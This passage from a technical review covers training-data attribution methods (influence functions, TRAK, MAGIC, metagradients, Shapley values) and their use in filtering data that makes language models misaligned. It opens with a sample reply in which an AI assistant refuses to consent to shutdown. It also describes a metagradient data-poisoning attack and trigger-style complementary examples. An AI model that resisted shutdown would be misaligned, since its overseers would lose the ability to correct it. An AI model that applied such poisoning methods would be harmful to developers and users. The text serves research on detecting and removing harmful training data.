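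One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential sequences merely shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave behind a lonely computer called Hal. A search for similar wording would probably have missed this scene.

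Many researchers avoid the Hessian altogether. *TracIn*, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up one-step estimates over checkpoints saved during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_t \eta_t\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta_t),\; \nabla_\theta\,\ell(z';\theta_t)\big\rangle$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $z'$ is a test example, and $\theta_t$ and $\eta_t$ are the parameters and learning rate at checkpoint $t$. TracIn does not assume that training reached a minimum, and it accounts for changes in the learner during training, but not for later updates weakening an example's effect. A common shortcut uses only the final checkpoint and replaces the inner product with cosine similarity, so that examples with large gradients do not dominate.

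TRAK, from the same Park and colleagues who proposed the linear datamodeling score, keeps a curvature correction but makes it small. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that compresses millions or billions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving inner products. If $x_i$ is the compressed gradient of the model's log-odds of answering example $i$ correctly, $X$ is the matrix with these vectors as rows, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, the score is

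$$\tau_i = x_{\text{test}}^\top\,(X^\top X)^{-1}\,x_i\,(1-p_i)$$

The matrix $X^\top X$ replaces the Hessian, and the factor $1-p_i$ reduces the scores of examples that the model already answers confidently. TRAK averages the results over several models trained on random subsets of the data, since a score from one run is noisy.

### Objections, and what the estimate does measure

Neural networks break the assumptions behind the derivation. Their loss is not convex, so there are many minima and a retrained network may end up at a different one. The loss is completely flat in some directions, so the Hessian has no inverse. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradient is not zero and the curvature can be negative.

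Koh and Liang's early results suggested that this might not matter much. They trained an image classifier with 2,616 parameters for 500,000 steps, and it still had not converged. After they added damping, the predicted and actual effects for the 100 most influential images had a correlation of 0.86.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that this success did not carry over to larger networks. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.87 for a similarly small network but 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15.

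Even in a tiny network where the team could compute the Hessian exactly, the correlation dropped from 0.97 to 0.51 when they trained without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Results also varied widely between test images for the same network.

Some of the mismatch on ImageNet may have come from the retraining runs. Basu and colleagues removed one image and continued training from the finished model. When they continued training with all the images, the loss on one of their two test images changed by 0.68, so the extra training could easily have a larger effect than removing an image. They suggested testing groups of examples instead of single examples.

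Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke the mismatch into five parts. Three of them come from differences between the influence calculation and real retraining:

- Retraining starts from scratch, while the calculation starts from the trained parameters.
- Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
- Retraining an unfinished model also gives it more time to learn from the other data.

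The other two are errors in the calculation itself, one from using a linear approximation and one from inverting the matrix imperfectly. The first three were larger in every neural network tested.

They concluded that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the result of retraining, which they named the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). With $\theta_s$ as the parameters when training stopped, it is the solution of

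$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_i D_i(\theta,\theta_s) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z;\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$$

Here $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's output on example $i$ has moved from its output at $\theta_s$. With $\varepsilon = -1/n$, the formula describes a trained model that unlearns $z$ while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to where they were. This is well defined even if training never reached a minimum.

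Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with three ways of measuring the effect of deleting a random example. The table shows rank correlations for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
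| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

This explains the estimates but does little to justify using them to filter a dataset and train again. The first column covers that case, and its correlations are close to zero. Bae and colleagues reply that many uses do not depend on predicting retraining exactly. One is finding mislabelled data, which Koh and Liang had done with a spam filter. After they flipped 10% of its training labels, checking emails in order of influence found the errors faster than checking those with the highest loss first. However, their filter was a logistic regression, for which the original theory holds.

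Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC only against the PBRF. They expect influence functions to miss cases where training reorganises a model's internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes the original form of influence functions as performing poorly in practice.

Influence functions may work better for fine-tuning than for training from scratch, because every fine-tuning run starts from the same pretrained model and usually stays fairly close to it. But Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line approximation became much less accurate as they removed more examples, and a useful filter may have to remove thousands. MAGIC, covered in the next section, differentiates through the training run itself, so it doesn't need to assume that the model is at a minimum. For approximations that take less compute, only retraining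 can show whether the scores are good enough.

### Filtering bad advice by influence

Paulo and colleagues' experiment on bad career advice is such a test. Removing the most influential fifth of the 5,900 examples lowered OLMo 3 7B's misalignment rate by about five percentage points, and removing the least influential fifth raised it by almost ten. Each run trained a rank-32 adapter for one epoch. Each condition had 12 runs, which combined four random initialisations with three orderings of the data.

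Because a judge's scores have no usable gradient, the team built one from the misaligned model's answers. They subtracted each question's average score from the scores of its answers, then summed the gradients of the answers' log-probabilities, weighted by these centred scores. Aligned and misaligned answers get weights of opposite sign, so whatever they share, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancels out.

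The scores came from either EK-FAC or cosine similarity between gradients at the final checkpoint. EK-FAC did only slightly better than cosine similarity, and the team used the faster cosine method for most of the other models. Both methods also worked on bad automotive and educational advice.

The same questions were used for scoring and testing, but the filter does not seem to be fitted to those particular questions. Scores computed from half the questions worked equally well on the full set, and scores from one type of question, such as everyday personal advice, also worked on the other types. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant made little difference. Ranking examples by their length or training loss was of little use.

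Influence scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. The team divided the examples into tenths by score and trained separate models on each. Models trained on the most influential tenth had misalignment rates about 20 percentage points above those trained on a random tenth, and models trained on the least influential tenth were about 20 points below. The rate clearly trended downward from the most to the least influential tenth, though it did not fall at every step. Filtering produced a much smaller gain of five points, probably because the remaining 80% of examples still included plenty that taught misalignment, many of them with low scores.

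The scores partly reflect how well an example teaches the narrow behavior of giving bad career advice. Models trained on only the least influential 20% of examples gave bad advice on career questions slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset. Removing high-scoring examples may therefore reduce broad misalignment partly because the model learns the narrow behavior less well. That would be a drawback if the developer wanted the model to learn that behavior.

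The comparison with WildGuard shows that detecting harmful text and predicting its effect are different tasks. In an even mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, while EK-FAC did so 91.7% of the time. But removing the top 20% of examples by EK-FAC score led to slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's top 20%, even though WildGuard's selection contained more of the bad advice.

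Reading the examples only partly explains their scores. One of the ten most influential tells a customer service worker to explain a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the ten least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. The team had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, confidence and other qualities, and found that wrong and overconfident advice tended to have more influence. But selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence.

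The scores come from a model that has already become misaligned. If they transferred fully between models, a small or disposable model could replace the learner in that first run.

Scores transferred only partially between models. On automotive advice, scores from different models usually had rank correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for repeated runs of the same model. On career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Taking scores from a model in the same family did not reliably help, and the best transferred scores for a Qwen or Llama model sometimes came from another family.

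Two related methods use influence estimates differently. Concept Influence traces a direction inside the model, rather than the model's answers, back to training data (covered in the section on internal activations). IF-Guide uses influence scores to suppress harmful tokens during training (covered in the section on capability gains).

### Other attempts to filter with influence scores

Most training sets contain a much smaller share of harmful material than the career advice data. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) hid 97 harmful chat exchanges among 41,700 harmless ones. Their method, DABUF, ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between each example's compressed gradient and a target gradient. Using the model's own harmful answers as the target worked badly, because most words in a long harmful answer are innocuous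 and obscure the signal. They instead used a classifier to find fewer than 200 suspicious training examples, checked them by hand, and used the confirmed ones as the target. DABUF therefore starts with a content filter and then looks for harmful examples the filter missed.

After removing the 100 highest-ranked examples, they retrained two models and tested them on harmful prompts.

| Model | No filtering | WildGuard | DABUF |
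|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93.3% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% |

The figures are the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer. There were only 30 prompts, so DABUF's lead over WildGuard comes to one prompt for Llama and four for Gemma. Llama also gave harmful answers to 66.7% of the prompts after training on harmless data alone, and filtering could hardly be expected to bring the rate below that. A second test hid a different set of harmful exchanges and used 20 prompts. DABUF reduced Llama's rate from 50% to 5%, while WildGuard reduced it to 15%. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, also found in one setting that removing 30 examples chosen by gradient similarity improved safety more than removing 30 chosen by WildGuard.

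Gender bias is harder for content filters to catch because the examples need not contain anything offensive. Pan and colleagues added 150 biased biographies to 10,000 ordinary ones and trained Llama to predict each person's occupation. The resulting model recognised male physicians 16 percentage points more often than female ones. DABUF's top 100 included 61 of the planted examples, but removing those 100 narrowed the gap only to 14 points, compared with 4 points when no examples were planted.

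Influence scores have done less well at cleaning up ordinary noise in *preference data*, which records people's choices between two answers. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a small reward model on about 8,500 pairs of summaries and scored each pair by its effect on 100 validation pairs. Removing the worst 10% raised accuracy by 1.5%, but the improvement over training on all the pairs was not statistically significant.

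Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also compared influence functions with gradient similarity, which was about as bad as random selection at finding harmful pairs but better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. They suspect that harmful examples lie in steeply curved directions, where leaving out the Hessian does the most damage. Paulo and colleagues found little difference between the two methods on bad advice, so the value of the curvature correction may depend on the data.

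## Gradients taken through the whole training run

Influence functions describe an idealised version of training that ends at a minimum of the loss. The *metagradient* is instead a derivative taken through the real run, and it measures how an early choice affects the final model's behaviour. Training is a long calculation from data to model, so in principle the chain rule gives this derivative. The metagradient does not require the run to have converged, and it accounts for every later update that strengthens or weakens an example's effect. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because a run may contain thousands of updates that each depend on the one before.

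### The backward recurrence

Let $w$ be a list of choices made before training, such as one weight for each example. Let $s_t$ be the state of training after $t$ steps, which includes the parameters and any running averages that the optimiser keeps. Each step turns one state into the next, and the behaviour measure depends on the last one:

$$s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, w), \qquad f(w) = \phi(s_T)$$

The metagradient is $\nabla_w f$. To compute it, let $a_t$ be the derivative of the final behaviour with respect to the state at step $t$. At the end of training, $a_T = \nabla\phi(s_T)$. An earlier state can affect the final behaviour only through the state that follows it, so the chain rule gives

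$$a_t = \Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}\Big)^{\top} a_{t+1}$$

The choices in $w$ enter at every step, and their total effect is the sum over steps:

$$\nabla_w f = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w}\Big)^{\top} a_{t+1}$$

One pass from the last training step back to the first gives the derivative for every weight, whereas working forwards would take a separate calculation for each one.

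Plain gradient descent makes the terms easier to recognise. If $w_i$ multiplies the loss of example $i$, $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$, and $H_t$ is the Hessian of that batch's loss, then

$$a_t = (I-\eta H_t)\,a_{t+1}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\sum_{t\,:\,i\in B_t}\big\langle a_{t+1},\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z_i;\theta_t)\big\rangle$$

The factor $I-\eta H_t$, which also appeared in the discussion of short horizons, describes how later updates gradually reduce an example's effect. TracIn uses the sum without these factors. Influence functions include them but assume constant curvature and an infinitely long training run.

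The earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows the difference. Suppose training starts at $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1 and stops after two steps. The parameter moves to 0.4 and then to 0.76, still far from the minimum at 4. With the weight of the 10 set to zero, the same two steps would end at about 0.289, so the true effect of removing it is a fall of 0.471. The second derivative is 1, so $a_2 = 1$ and $a_1 = 0.9$, and the metagradient is

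$$\frac{0.1}{4}\big[(10-0)\times 0.9 + (10-0.4)\times 1\big] = 0.465$$

This predicts a fall of 0.465. Applied to the same unfinished model, the influence function predicts a fall of 2.31.

### REPLAY

The recurrence needs the training states in reverse order, but training produces them in forward order. Standard software for automatic differentiation would store every intermediate result of the run, which would take terabytes even for a small digit classifier. Storing only the state after each step takes less space, but still too much. With Adam, each state of a 2-billion-parameter model takes about 24 gigabytes, so a run of 10,000 steps would need 240 terabytes.

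Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, solved this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which recomputes most of the states when it needs them:

1. Train the model with all randomness fixed, including the order of the data. Divide the run into $k$ equal segments and save only the first state of each.
2. Go to the last segment, rerun it from its saved state, and divide it into $k$ smaller segments in the same way. Continue until a segment contains only $k$ consecutive states.
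3. Apply the recurrence backwards through those states, then delete them.
4. Move to the segment before and repeat, until the recurrence reaches the start of training.

The randomness must be fixed so that a rerun reproduces the original states exactly. The reruns at each level of division add up to one full training run, and there are $\log_k T$ levels. REPLAY therefore performs as many training steps as $1+\log_k T$ full runs and stores about $k\log_k T$ states. For 10,000 steps and $k=10$, that means five runs and 40 states, which reduces storage from 240 terabytes to about one. Choosing $k=100$ reduces the work to three runs but requires storing 200 states.

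Differentiating a training step means differentiating the gradient calculation inside it, which takes two to three times as many operations. It also needs 32-bit arithmetic and can't use some of the specialised software that makes ordinary training fast.

### Why ordinary training gives useless metagradients

An exact derivative can still be a poor forecast. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training set-ups, many of the metagradients were infinite, and they generally did not help in choosing better data. As with influence functions, the forecast extrapolates from the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight to the effect of removing the example. If the model's final behaviour varies erratically as the weight changes, the slope at one point is a poor guide to the total change.

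One possible cause is that the recurrence multiplies $a_t$ by a new factor at every step. In directions where the curvature is negative or $\eta H_t$ is greater than 2, that factor makes the derivative larger. Over thousands of steps, even a slight increase at each step compounds into an enormous number.

Engstrom and colleagues call a training procedure *metasmooth* if its metagradient changes only slowly as $w$ changes. To test this cheaply, they train three models, with choices $w$, $w+hv$ and $w+2hv$, where $v$ is a random direction and $h$ is a small number. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in parameter $j$ between the first model and the second, and $\Delta'_j$ the change between the second and the third. The score is

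$$\hat S = \sum_j \frac{d_j}{\sum_l d_l}\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta'_j), \qquad d_j = |\Delta_j + \Delta'_j|$$

It equals 1 if every parameter keeps moving in the same direction, and it gives more weight to the parameters that move furthest.

They then tried a fixed list of changes to the training set-up and kept the combinations that raised the score. For a small image classifier, the changes that helped included a wider network, normalising each layer's values before the nonlinear function instead of after it, and scaling down the final outputs. These changes reduced accuracy slightly. The score was a good predictor of how far metagradients could shift the model's validation loss.

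### Choosing data with metagradients

To select data, Engstrom and colleagues start with a random selection and train on it. At one step of the run, they add every candidate in the pool to the loss with a weight of zero. This leaves training unchanged but lets them compute how slightly increasing each candidate's weight would change the final loss on a set of target examples. They pick a random share of the candidates, add one copy of each that would lower the target loss, and remove one copy of each that would raise it. Then they train on the new selection and repeat.

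They entered this method in DataComp-small, a competition to choose training data for a model that matches images with captions. Its average score over 38 tests beat random selection by about twice as much as the previous best had. They also selected fine-tuning data for Gemma 2B, a small open language model, from a pool of 270,679 examples.

| Fine-tuning data | BBH (reasoning) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
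|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Selected by metagradients | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The gains over LESS are real but small for a method that needs a training run and a metagradient at every round. The method also showed signs of overfitting, which is unsurprising because it adjusts 270,679 counts to fit a few target examples.

Metagradients can also be used to make data harmful. Engstrom and colleagues altered 1,000 of 40,000 training images to increase the final model's errors as much as possible. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had lowered it by less than one point. The altered images still cut accuracy by ten points when used to train an ordinary model that was not metasmooth, so conclusions from a metasmooth set-up can carry over to an ordinary one.

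### MAGIC and the exact influence function

When $w$ contains the data weights, the metagradient is the derivative of a behaviour measure with respect to the weight of each training example. That is the definition of the influence function. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, therefore use REPLAY to compute it exactly, without approximating the Hessian. The forecast for removing any set of examples $S$ is

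$$f(\text{without } S) \;\approx\; f(\text{all data}) - \sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

A single metagradient gives a forecast for every possible subset, because only the sum changes.

MAGIC predicts how one particular training run would have turned out with different data. Most attribution methods predict the average over many random seeds, and no method can predict the part of the result that depends on the seed if the seed isn't fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the order of the data when computing the scores and when retraining to check them, so any difference between two runs must come from a change in the training data.

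In these tests, MAGIC was far more accurate than earlier methods. The tests repeatedly removed a random 1% of the training data and compared the predicted losses with the real ones. For an image classifier, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.96, against 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma 2B, fine-tuned on instructions with LoRA, it was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, which an admission rule with a fixed threshold requires. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were of the wrong order of magnitude.

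MAGIC's accuracy declined as more data was removed, because its formula is still a straight-line approximation. The tests removed at most 20% of the data, chosen at random, so Paulo and colleagues' filter, which dropped the top-ranked 20%, would be a harder case for MAGIC than any of them.

Computing one metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single test image, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer. But MAGIC needs a new metagradient for each behaviour measure, whereas the computation for TRAK and EK-FAC hardly grows as measures are added. MAGIC also needs metasmooth training. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it was enough to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the data from those steps then can't be scored. This should matter less in fine-tuning, which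 starts from a pretrained model anyway.

### Long runs and new seeds

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on much longer runs, training small language models from scratch on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts, verbal instructions and code. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, and the test set had 200 problems that add and then multiply.

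In an experiment on a model with 86 million parameters, the derivative through all 30,518 training steps grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over the whole run, it grew by a factor of more than $10^{50}$, which is too large for 32-bit arithmetic, so about 45% of the scores came out infinite or undefined. Capping the size of the derivative made the scores finite but not useful. The LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, and neither result was distinguishable from chance with only 12 retraining runs per seed.

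MAGIC worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took saved checkpoints of a 152-million-parameter model, trained each for another 100 steps on new data, and scored only that data. The median LDS was 0.99 in three of these windows and 0.86 in the fourth, which began just as the model started to solve test problems. In a smaller model, the LDS ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 for 100-step windows, then fell to 0.28 at 200 steps and −0.08 at 400. One-step forecasts from the starting checkpoints had an LDS close to zero, even over windows where MAGIC did well.

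Many fine-tuning runs, including the 43-update run on insecure code, are short enough for this to be encouraging. However, the rankings applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the correlation between the old and new rankings of the same data was never above 0.09. A developer could keep the same seed and data order when retraining without the flagged examples. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging the scores over several seeds, but the runs agree so little that this might take dozens of seeds. Rankings may be more stable in fine-tuning, since they agreed well across repeated runs in the bad-advice experiment, although those scores came from a different method.

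The scores were also a poor guide to removing a whole category of data. Worked examples made up more than twice their expected share of both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5%, so their average score was close to zero. When Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples and continued training for eight epochs, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletion. This was partly because only the worked examples used the same format as the test. Even so, someone relying on the average score would have concluded that the whole category could be removed with little effect.

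### Forecasts for many questions at once

A developer may want a separate forecast for each of hundreds of test questions, and MAGIC would need one replay for each. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this cost by measuring mixtures of questions. Let $Y$ be the table of influence scores, with one row per question and one column per training example. Let $V$ contain the gradient of each question's behaviour measure at the end of training, and let $J$ contain the derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the data weights. Then $Y = V^\top J$. A replay that starts from a mixture of gradients $Vz$ returns

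$$(Vz)^\top J = z^\top Y$$

which is the same mixture of the rows of $Y$.

This also means that an overall measure needs only one replay. For example, Paulo and colleagues combine the answers to all their questions into one measure of misalignment.

To estimate the separate rows, Chen and colleagues measure a limited number of mixtures and approximate each row by the closest combination of the results. They offer two ways to choose the mixtures, MAGE and SPELL. MAGE is designed to recover the whole table of scores as accurately as possible, which favours questions with large scores. SPELL weights every question equally and better predicts the results of retraining. The table shows the LDS for SPELL with 500 questions, after removing a random 1% of the data.

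| Replays | Image classifier | 92-million-parameter language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

A tenth of the replays gives less than two-fifths of the accuracy. This is a considerable loss, though still better than choosing the mixtures at random, which scored 0.25 and 0.32 with 50 replays. Recovering the table with low overall error does not guarantee a high LDS. With 100 replays on the image task, MAGE's overall error was only 16%, but its LDS was 0.34, because a few questions with large scores account for most of the table's total size.

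### Learning a rule for weighting data

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use metagradients to adjust the weight of each example gradually instead of dropping examples. They tested this on reward models, which train on preference data. If $r_\theta$ is the score, $y^+$ the preferred answer to prompt $x$ and $y^-$ the other answer, the loss on a pair is

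$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A model that cannot tell the answers apart has a loss of 0.693.

The training data were 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a website where people judge chatbots' answers. The target was a smaller set of comparisons on science, mathematics and coding, labeled by qualified annotators or by checking whether the answers were correct. Driss and colleagues gave every training comparison equal weight, then repeatedly moved these weights in the direction that would lower the loss on the target set.

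They usually divided the run into ten segments, computed the metagradient for one segment, updated the weights and then went on to the next, instead of differentiating through the full run each time. On the full dataset, each segment was about 120 steps long, close to the length at which Lee and colleagues found metagradients reliable.

On test examples from the same domain as the target, the learned weights gave a loss of 0.578, about 15% lower than with equal weights. The best selection method, TRAK, had its lowest loss, 0.619, when it discarded only a tenth of the data. When each method kept only its top-ranked tenth, the loss was 1.02 for TRAK and above 1.7 for TracIn and influence functions, much worse than guessing. This is probably because the selected data were skewed. People had preferred the shorter answer in 40% of all pairs, but in 81% of the pairs that TracIn kept, so the reward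 model could have learned to reward brevity. Driss and colleagues did not test directly whether it had.

They also tested two horizons, using 30,000 comparisons and a run of 234 steps. One version differentiated through the whole run, and the other through a single step at a time, as in Ren and colleagues' method for reweighting examples. The one-step version did significantly worse, which Driss and colleagues suggest could explain why some earlier attempts to learn data weights failed. Because the two versions share the same data, model and target, this is probably the clearest evidence that one-step forecasts miss something important.

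One weight per example is of no use for data that arrives later. Driss and colleagues therefore also learned a rule that computes a weight from the text:

$$w(z) = \log\big(1 + e^{\,\psi^\top e(z) + \psi_0}\big)$$

Here $e(z)$ is an embedding, a list of 4,608 numbers that a separate, fixed model produces to represent the prompt and the two answers. Only $\psi$ and $\psi_0$ are learned. The rule performed about as well as separate weights. The rule was learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 comparisons, then applied to the full dataset and to models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It improved on equal weights at every size, without computing any more metagradients.

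A developer could therefore run the compute-intensive calculation only once, on a small model. But the finished rule works like a content filter, since its results depend only on the text and not on the model being trained. It would probably miss the numbers that transmit a fondness for owls unless the embedding happened to capture the hidden trait.

The choice of target also matters. When the target was a set of expert-level questions, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones overfitted the target set. The target can also be something that would make a poor training loss. Driss and colleagues wanted a reward model whose average scores ranked chatbots in the same order as human judges. Training directly on a smooth version of the rank correlation gave a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.54 for the usual loss. Keeping the usual loss and choosing the data weights to improve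 the ranking gave 0.63. A measure of misalignment could also be the target if it had a usable gradient.

### The bilevel problem and the penalty method

Choosing data in this way is a *bilevel* optimisation problem, in which one minimisation contains another. The outer problem looks for data weights that give a low loss on trusted validation data, and the inner problem trains the model on the weighted data. Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, write it as

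$$\min_{\omega,\,\theta}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i(\omega)\,\ell(z_i;\theta')$$

The softmax $\sigma_i(\omega)$ turns a list of arbitrary numbers into positive weights that add up to one. This prevents the trivial solution of giving everything a weight of zero, but it also means the method can never reject a whole dataset.

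Metagradients solve the outer problem by differentiating through the inner one. The *penalty method* avoids this by adding the inner loss to the outer loss and minimising both together:

$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma(\omega,\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i(\omega)\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

A large $\gamma$ forces the model to fit the weighted training data well. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step on $\theta$ and a gradient step on $\omega$, and each needs only ordinary gradients. Differentiating the softmax shows what the second step does:

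$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_\gamma}{\partial\omega_i} = \frac{\gamma}{N}\,\sigma_i(\omega)\big(\ell(z_i;\theta) - \bar\ell\,\big), \qquad \bar\ell = \sum_j\sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell(z_j;\theta)$$

An example's weight falls if its loss is above the weighted average and rises if its loss is below it. The validation data affect the weights only through the model. Because the model also has to fit the validation data, examples that conflict with them should keep a high loss, and their weights should gradually fall.

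Xiao and colleagues prove that the best solution puts all the weight on examples compatible with the validation data. The proof assumes that one set of parameters could fit every training example perfectly, and that some but not all of the examples are compatible with the best fit to the validation data. They also prove that the algorithm gets close to this solution in a finite number of steps, but only for a one-layer transformer whose vocabulary is at least as large as the total number of response tokens in the training and validation data. With responses of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 150,000 would allow 1,500 examples.

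In a real run, an example may have a high loss simply because it is difficult, and a harmful example that is easy to predict may keep its weight. The penalty method takes much less compute than a metagradient, but it doesn't directly estimate what removing an example would do. Xiao and colleagues also applied it to safety, which is covered in the section on separating misaligned lessons from capability gains.

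## Data valuation and the combined effect of examples

Most of the forecasts described so far, including MAGIC's, predict a group's effect by adding up the scores of its individual examples. These sums are inaccurate when examples overlap, as the bad career advice examples seem to.

*Data valuation* uses scores that average an example's effect over many combinations with other data. The best known is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied it to training data, partly so that people could be paid fairly for data about themselves.

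### The Shapley value

Let $U(S)$ be the change in the behaviour measure when the learner trains on a set $S$ instead of on nothing. Imagine adding the $n$ examples of a dataset $D$ in a random order, retraining after each one, and recording how much $U$ changes when example $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\mathrm{Sh}_i = \frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\big]$$

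The binomial coefficient is the number of sets of each size that leave out $i$, so every size gets the same total weight. In most research $U$ is accuracy, and a high value marks a useful example. If $U$ is a misalignment score, an example with a high value tends to make the model more misaligned.

The Shapley value is the only score that satisfies four axioms:

- *Null player*: an example that never changes $U$, whatever data it joins, has a value of zero.
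- *Symmetry*: two examples that always have the same effect have the same value. Exact copies share the credit equally, so their values can't help a developer choose which copy to keep.
- *Linearity*: if $U$ is a sum of several measures, an example's value is the sum of its values for each. A developer can value the data for each test question separately and add the results.
- *Efficiency*: the values of all the examples add up to $U(D)$, the effect of the whole dataset.

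### Redundant and complementary examples

Suppose a dataset contains three examples, A, B and C. A and B are duplicates, and training on either or both raises a misalignment score by 0.4. C has no effect. Removing either A or B from the full set leaves the score unchanged because the other remains. All three leave-one-out effects are therefore zero, although A and B cause the entire increase.

The Shapley value does better here. A adds 0.4 in the half of the orders where it comes before B, and nothing in the rest. A and B therefore each have a value of 0.2, and C has a value of zero.

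Examples can also matter only in combination. For instance, one might introduce a code word and another might explain what to do when it appears. The table compares this case with duplicates and with two examples that act independently.

| A and B are | Score with A only | Score with B only | Score with both | Fall after removing A from the full set | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
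| Redundant | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Complementary | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A filter that tests examples one at a time can therefore fail in two ways. If it removes each example from the full set and checks whether the model improves, it will keep both redundant examples. If it adds each example to a clean set, as the RONI spam defence does, it will catch the redundant examples but admit both complementary ones. The Shapley value is positive in every case, but it is always 0.2, so it doesn't show whether dropping A would remove all of the misalignment, half of it or none.

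Each copy's value also shrinks as the number of copies grows. A thousand copies of A would each have a value of 0.0004, so a filter with a fixed threshold would probably let them all through.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, worked out the effect of duplicates exactly for linear regression. Removing all $c$ copies of an example changes a prediction by

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-c\,h}$$

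times as much as removing one copy. Here $h$ is the example's *leverage*, which measures how strongly its own label affects the model's prediction for it. With ten copies and a leverage of 0.09, removing all of them has 91 times the effect of removing one. The opposite can happen too. Removing the two examples with the largest individual effects sometimes changes the prediction less than removing just one of them. A ranking can therefore pick the wrong group even when every individual score is exactly right.

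### Estimating the values by retraining

An exact calculation needs a training run for every possible subset. Three examples have eight subsets, while the number of subsets of the 5,900 pieces of career advice has 1,777 digits.

Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling random orders of the examples. For each order, they add the examples one at a time, retrain after each addition, and credit the example with the change in the score. Once the score is close to that of the full dataset, they stop and give the remaining examples zero credit for that order. A random 5% of the career advice was enough for the full effect, so an order might stop after about 300 examples. That would still take about 300 training runs per order, and a good estimate needs many orders.

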